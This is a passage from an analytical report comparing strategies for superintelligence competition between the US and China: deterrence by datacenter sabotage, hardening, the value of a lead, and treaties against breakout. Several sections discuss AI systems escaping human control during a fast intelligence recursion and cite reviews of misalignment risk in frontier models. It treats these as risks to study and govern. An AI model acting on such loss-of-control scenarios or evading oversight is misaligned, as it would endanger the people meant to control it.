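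Leaders would also have to decide to attack. Governments currently see training AI as normal business and bombing a datacenter as outrageous, so Wildeford and Delaney think leaders would need to be very confident that they were about to lose everything before they attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers already have the job of getting into rivals' systems, and that norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

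Military hackers can prepare an attack long before any leader wants to order it. According to Mazarr, most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no foreseeable moment of defeat. Delaney finds that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. They may change their minds, but would have to do so while an attack was still possible.

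### Attacks on real datacenters

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The attacks disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services, as The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported. The Uptime Institute, a datacenter standards body, considered this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

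Nothing in this reporting suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from developing AI. Its Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because the US military used it, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*. The military's use of the site might have included running existing AI, since it runs a version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

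The strikes show that a government at war may treat datacenters as targets, and that cheap drones can put them out of service. They are much weaker evidence about whether China would attack an AI project on American soil in peacetime, because Iran was already fighting and the sites were in two small countries without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That is a closer match because those efforts were meant to keep a rival from getting a weapon. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet.

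American datacenters may be less protected than their importance warrants. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, June 2026) warned that they were becoming more attractive targets for sabotage and military attack. The government still had not classed the industry as critical infrastructure, which would bring federal coordination on security.

### Whether sabotage would cost enough

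Even reliable sabotage might not deter a determined state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in the earlier RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), that a state that halted its AI development would bear "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Since the state would lose its program either way, it might as well continue.

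A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not one used by RAND or by Hendrycks and Khoja. Suppose a state that holds back gets 0. A state that races gets V if it succeeds and loses c if a rival sabotages it, where c is the harm beyond losing the program itself. With a probability p of success, racing has an average payoff of pV − (1 − p)c. Racing is better than holding back, on average, when p is greater than c/(V + c).

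If c, the loss from a failed race, is 0, which is roughly the RAND objection, racing is worthwhile at any chance of success. Suppose instead that V, the gain from a successful race, is 10 and c is 1. Racing is then worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 9%, so sabotage would have to work about 91% of the time to deter it. If c rises to 10, the threshold rises to 50%.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in effect that c is well above 0, because rivals would escalate against a state that kept going and the state would have to spend heavily to protect its project. Escalation would raise c, but for c to reach 10, rivals would have to threaten harm as great as the prize, which is dominance over every other state. Losing some datacenters would be far less harmful than that, so the threat would have to be something like a major war. Abecassis likewise concludes that MAIM would probably have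 to rely on punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Spending on protection, by contrast, can make racing more attractive despite the expense, because it also improves the chance of success. Suppose it costs 1 whether or not an attack comes. With c at 1, the threshold rises from 9% to 18%. But if the same spending raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%, the average payoff from racing rises from 0.1 to 1.3.

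Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer, which is to aim threats at the riskiest kinds of development, such as a recursion. A state that avoided those could keep the datacenters and commercial AI that it might lose in an attack. This raises c without a threat of war. It also weakens RAND's assumption that holding back means losing the whole program. However, the proposal requires both sides to be able to tell a recursion from ordinary research.

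The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly the fear that a rival will race, which makes holding back worth less than 0. If a state expects to lose 5 by letting its rival go ahead, the threshold falls from 50% to 25% when c is 10, and when c is 1 the state races whatever its chances. But leaders who feared losing control of superintelligence would value building it less, and cautious ones might refuse a gamble with a positive expected value. The calculation also treats sabotage as a single event, although a state could rebuild and its rivals could attack again.

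Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would press on if it expected a strong response, but they say MAIM would be useful even if one did. Sabotage would slow that state down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". Saying that MAIM would still be useful is a much weaker claim than saying that no state would dare to try. The threat might even speed a project up because, as Mazarr points out, a state could prevent sabotage by reaching superintelligence first.

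### Hardening or staying vulnerable

The two proposals conflict most directly over how to secure labs and datacenters. Aschenbrenner wants them locked down, while MAIM requires them to be secure against terrorists but vulnerable to rival states. *America's Superintelligence Project* has unusually detailed evidence on whether one site could be both.

In November 2024 the Harrises, who work at Gladstone AI, toured a datacenter of about $2 billion with former special forces soldiers. One soldier described an attack that would cost $20,000 to $30,000, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. The published version blacks out the method, so outside experts can't check the estimate.

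A terrorist group could afford that attack, so MAIM's standard would require the site to guard against it. The Harrises estimate that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The fix would also stop rival states from using a cheap, quiet form of sabotage, but they would still have methods that terrorists lack. China could tamper with the parts it supplies or use missiles.

A datacenter could therefore be safe from terrorists and still exposed to sabotage by China. But ordinary security prevents some of the mildest forms of sabotage and leaves missile strikes possible. So Delaney advises supporters of MAIM not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity, since states that can disrupt a project by hacking have less need to bomb it.

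Preventing theft is harder to reconcile with mutual vulnerability to sabotage. The Harrises argue that a state in a race can't protect its model weights unless it also protects the datacenter itself. If sabotage shut down its most secure datacenter, the state would have to stop work or move to a less secure one, where spies could steal the weights. The Harrises credit Hendrycks with pointing out that if both countries only want to keep each other from building superintelligence, the victim can instead lock its weights away and wait. MAIM's combination of secure weights and vulnerable datacenters would thus work badly during a race, when the world would need it most, though it could work between states that had already stopped racing.

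The Harrises take the threat of sabotage as seriously as Hendrycks does but draw the opposite conclusion. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former officers of the National Security Agency, thought the most likely outcome on the present course was that an adversary would steal a leading American lab's model and sabotage the lab just before it reached superintelligence. The Harrises want the United States to protect its labs and disrupt Chinese projects, whether or not it starts a national project. They accept that no site can be completely secure, but want enough protection that investigators could trace any attack to its source, so that the threat of retaliation would deter attackers.

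A threat of retaliation could protect a datacenter much as thick walls would. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, called this "effective hardening" and thought it plausible but destabilizing. Physical hardening would take longer. Several teams have looked at bringing existing datacenters up to the standard the Harrises want and have tentatively concluded that it can't be done. The United States would need a new site, which China could watch being built. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states formally agree not to build such hardened datacenters.

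Mazarr would rather have both sides harden, disperse and hide their AI systems, and promise not to attack each other's. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because the nuclear peace depended on each side having weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient.

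The Cold War supports both sides of this argument. The superpowers protected their missile submarines but agreed to limit their missile defenses. Mazarr treats a datacenter like a submarine, while Hendrycks and his co-authors treat it like a missile defense. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, they are right that a hardened datacenter would frighten the other side. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, without giving any country such an advantage. If he is right, hardening would be fairly safe, but China would also have much less reason to sabotage an American project.

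## Whether a lead makes superintelligence safer

If the threat of sabotage failed to stop an American project, the United States might reach superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner thinks the size of its lead would greatly affect how safely it got there. In *Situational Awareness* he calls a lead of about two years healthy and contrasts it with a lead of two months.

### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner expects that at some critical point in the intelligence explosion, developers may have to pause for perhaps six months to check that they can trust their newest systems. They might also need to move much of their computing power from building stronger AI to alignment research, which tries to make AI do what its developers intend. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead for this, but one only two months ahead would be too afraid of its rival to slow down. It might still win,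 but he thinks the struggle could bring the world close to destroying itself.

Both texts use a tenfold speedup in research to show how fast an intelligence explosion might go. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold them back, so he assumes only ten times the progress from about a million times the effort. *Superintelligence Strategy* applies the same factor to AI development as a whole.

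At ten times the normal pace, a country that starts two months before its rival is 20 months of ordinary progress ahead when the rival starts. If it then pauses for six months, the rival catches up in two months and gets 40 months of ordinary progress ahead in the other four. At the normal pace, the same pause would also use up the two-month lead, but the rival would end up only four months ahead. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead.

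Automated researchers could also work on safety. If they sped up safety research tenfold too, a two-month pause would allow 20 months' worth of it, and a short lead would be more useful than Aschenbrenner suggests. But the developers would be relying on safety work by the same systems they were trying to check.

### The danger of a full-speed recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people start an intelligence recursion at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its developers would have to begin with unreliable safeguards, and they could not rehearse the later stages without risking a loss of control. Human inspection would help, but it would slow the AIs to a human pace, which a country in a close race would be reluctant to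 accept.

Superintelligence Strategy argues from general reasoning and gives no probability for "highly likely". It also describes a recursion without the pauses that Aschenbrenner wants a lead to allow. He agrees that the risks would be extremely hard to manage in a close race. The two sides therefore disagree less about the danger of a recursion than about whether the leading country would slow down.

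Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition would make leaders reckless. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and when Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, Compton said three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher. If two countries each independently took a 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%.

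The physicists could calculate that their risk was below Compton's limit, but nobody can yet calculate the risk of losing control of an AI system. A government that took Compton's limit literally could not start a recursion until someone invented a way to measure such small risks, and six months of extra testing would probably not be enough.

Evidence on current models shows that such confidence is still far off. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work with the AI evaluation group METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely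 on Anthropic's internal report. Its conclusion is still a problem for anyone planning a recursion, because limited ability is the one protection that superintelligence would certainly remove.

### How a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument Aschenbrenner's premises that the first superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If the United States were far ahead, China would have good reason to attack before the project finished. If China thought it could still win, it might not attack, but the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

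A healthy lead would thus reduce the risk of losing control but raise the risk of war. With a tenfold speedup, a country two years ahead would make 20 years of ordinary progress before its rival's speedup began, and a rival that saw this coming would be alarmed. The risk of war is smaller if China would hesitate to attack a nuclear power, as the objections to MAIM suggest.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that one country could pull decisively ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop new ways to control it. The same speed that makes military dominance more plausible would therefore make the system that provides it more dangerous.

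Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing leaves less time for safety research. If it makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of ability before a stronger system replaces it. Testing is also much less useful if a country can't risk stopping when a test goes badly. Laws and international negotiations take time as well, and better AI may not make them much faster.

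Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that safety researchers need advanced AI, both to study and to help with their work, so slower development would slow their research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true of technical research, but reply that better alignment wouldn't stop a government from misusing AI that obeyed it perfectly, or prevent a war started by a country that was losing the race.

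They also doubt that the winner would dominate. A very advanced system might overwhelm a country with today's AI, but not one whose AI was only slightly worse. Followers can often catch up cheaply by training their models on a leader's answers or by stealing its weights. If a small lead doesn't bring dominance and a large one is hard to keep, trying to win may not be worth the risk.

Finally, they argue that an American race to AGI could provoke a Chinese one. In 2025, they saw no sign that China was already racing. But they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. Aschenbrenner advises planning for a full Chinese effort, so the case against him is strongest while China has not decided whether to race.

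### How large a lead is possible

In December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so their actual lead may be larger. It is probably still well short of two years, so the United States would have to widen its lead before it could use the extra time to make superintelligence safer.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a national project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is around 10,000 times as many calculations as GPT-4 needed, and the existing trend would reach it roughly two years later. They assumed that the United States would spend about $244 billion a year on computing, or 0.8% of its national income, the share that went to NASA at the peak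 of the Apollo program.

The project would use the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could get the electricity by giving the project priority over other users. Without the extra spending, pooling the country's AI chips in one organization would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and gain about a year.

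Being two years ahead of the old trend would not guarantee the two-year lead over China that Aschenbrenner calls healthy, because China could start its own project or steal the results. The estimate also assumes ample money and political support. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the chip supply and that large training runs need time-consuming trials first. Since no such project has begun, the 2027 date is probably out of reach.

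The estimate suggests how Aschenbrenner's plan could work in the best case. If a project gained two years and spent all of them on safety, superintelligence would arrive at about the same time as without the project, but researchers would have had two extra years with the most advanced systems. This requires China not to speed up in response, and the American government to give up the advantage it had paid for.

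*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a national program with a different purpose. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Their program would be public and civilian, modeled on Apollo. It would fund safety research, new technical approaches, energy and education, and help people use AI in fields such as health care. It would also include careful diplomacy with China.

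They reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage merely by existing. They think the advantage will go to the country that uses AI best throughout its economy and armed forces. They also think the United States might lose a race to build datacenters and power plants, because China has been adding generating capacity five times as fast. They expect a secret military project to damage public trust in AI, much as the association with nuclear weapons damaged trust in nuclear power.

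The US government's Genesis Mission is closer to this proposal than to The Project. An open program would probably worry China less, but it would also share more of what it learned. That sharing would matter little if Chessen and Martell are right to doubt that AI will produce wonder weapons, but a great deal if Aschenbrenner is right that it will. Civilian leadership would not be enough to reassure Beijing, since the civilian-led Apollo program was itself a race against the Soviet Union.

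### Treaties and the problem of breakout

Aschenbrenner expects secret cheating, or "breakout", to wreck any treaty to slow down AI, though such a treaty could otherwise make a lead unnecessary. He contrasts it with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by cheating. If both had given up all their weapons, a country that secretly built a few would have gained a huge advantage. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a head start of a few months could bring dominance.

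Katzke and Futerman think Aschenbrenner misjudges the incentives. The race he describes resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that the countries instead face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too, because even the winner of a race risks war and loss of control. Inspections can be imperfect as long as they give each side enough confidence that the other is holding back.

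The payoffs determine how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before holding back becomes the better choice. The table gives the payoffs in the two academic papers and in an invented variation where misplaced trust does much more harm. The last row gives the minimum confidence as a probability, which is this report's own calculation.

| Result for one country | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Invented variation |
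|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| It races alone | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Confidence needed | 11% | 33% | 86% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their percentages are meant only to rank the outcomes. Both papers treat holding back alone as only slightly worse than a race between the two countries. Aschenbrenner would object, because he thinks the free world might not survive holding back alone. He thinks cooperation is still possible, but it would take very good inspections.

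Katzke and Futerman's own example partly supports Aschenbrenner. In it, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considered these two outcomes equally bad would build superintelligence.

They are optimistic about inspections because a superintelligence project would need the largest datacenters, which satellites could see. They also expect such a project to be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI work, but this has become harder to believe. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July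 models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. That fits Abecassis's warning that a recursion would have no clear beginning. It could also happen inside datacenters that a lab already has.

Inspectors would also see valuable secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but removed from the published version most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. American labs would be far more reluctant to show such material to Chinese inspectors. Katzke and Futerman recognize this conflict between openness and security but think countries would accept some leaks because a race would be so much worse.

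### Bargaining before or after victory

Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy* both reject treaties that rely on voluntary restraint, but both end with a negotiated settlement. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in exchange for noninterference and shared benefits.

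Aschenbrenner models his deal on nuclear nonproliferation, under which countries without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear technology. That is a good precedent for a deal with smaller countries but a poor one for a deal with China. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the nonproliferation treaty in the 1960s, when each could already destroy the other. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. Aschenbrenner could answer that a country behind on superintelligence might never catch up, so China would have no better choice than to trust American promises.

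Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to bargain while each can still disable the others' projects, and do not intend the standoff to last for decades. Countries that want better AI would accept inspections to avoid sabotage, and wealth from AI would give them more reason to cooperate. Countries could then allow a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits.

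This route deals better with the control problem, because nobody would have to hurry. But a country could still break out by running a faster project in secret while taking part in the supervised one. The threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the threat to weaken as better chips and algorithms reduce the need for large datacenters. They are unsure whether deterrence is wise, but think it might buy time for cooperation, which they prefer.

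Two proposals of 30 November 2026 would also set limits before anyone has won the race to superintelligence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only when they can show adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They would measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers could easily game this measure, which would make a treaty based on it hard to enforce.

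The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the same day for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that includes disclosure of risks and independent checks. China belongs to the G20, so the compact could in principle cover both rivals, whereas OpenAI's plan applies to labs. Neither plan has been agreed yet, and Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks would both expect countries to break any agreement that had no means of enforcement.
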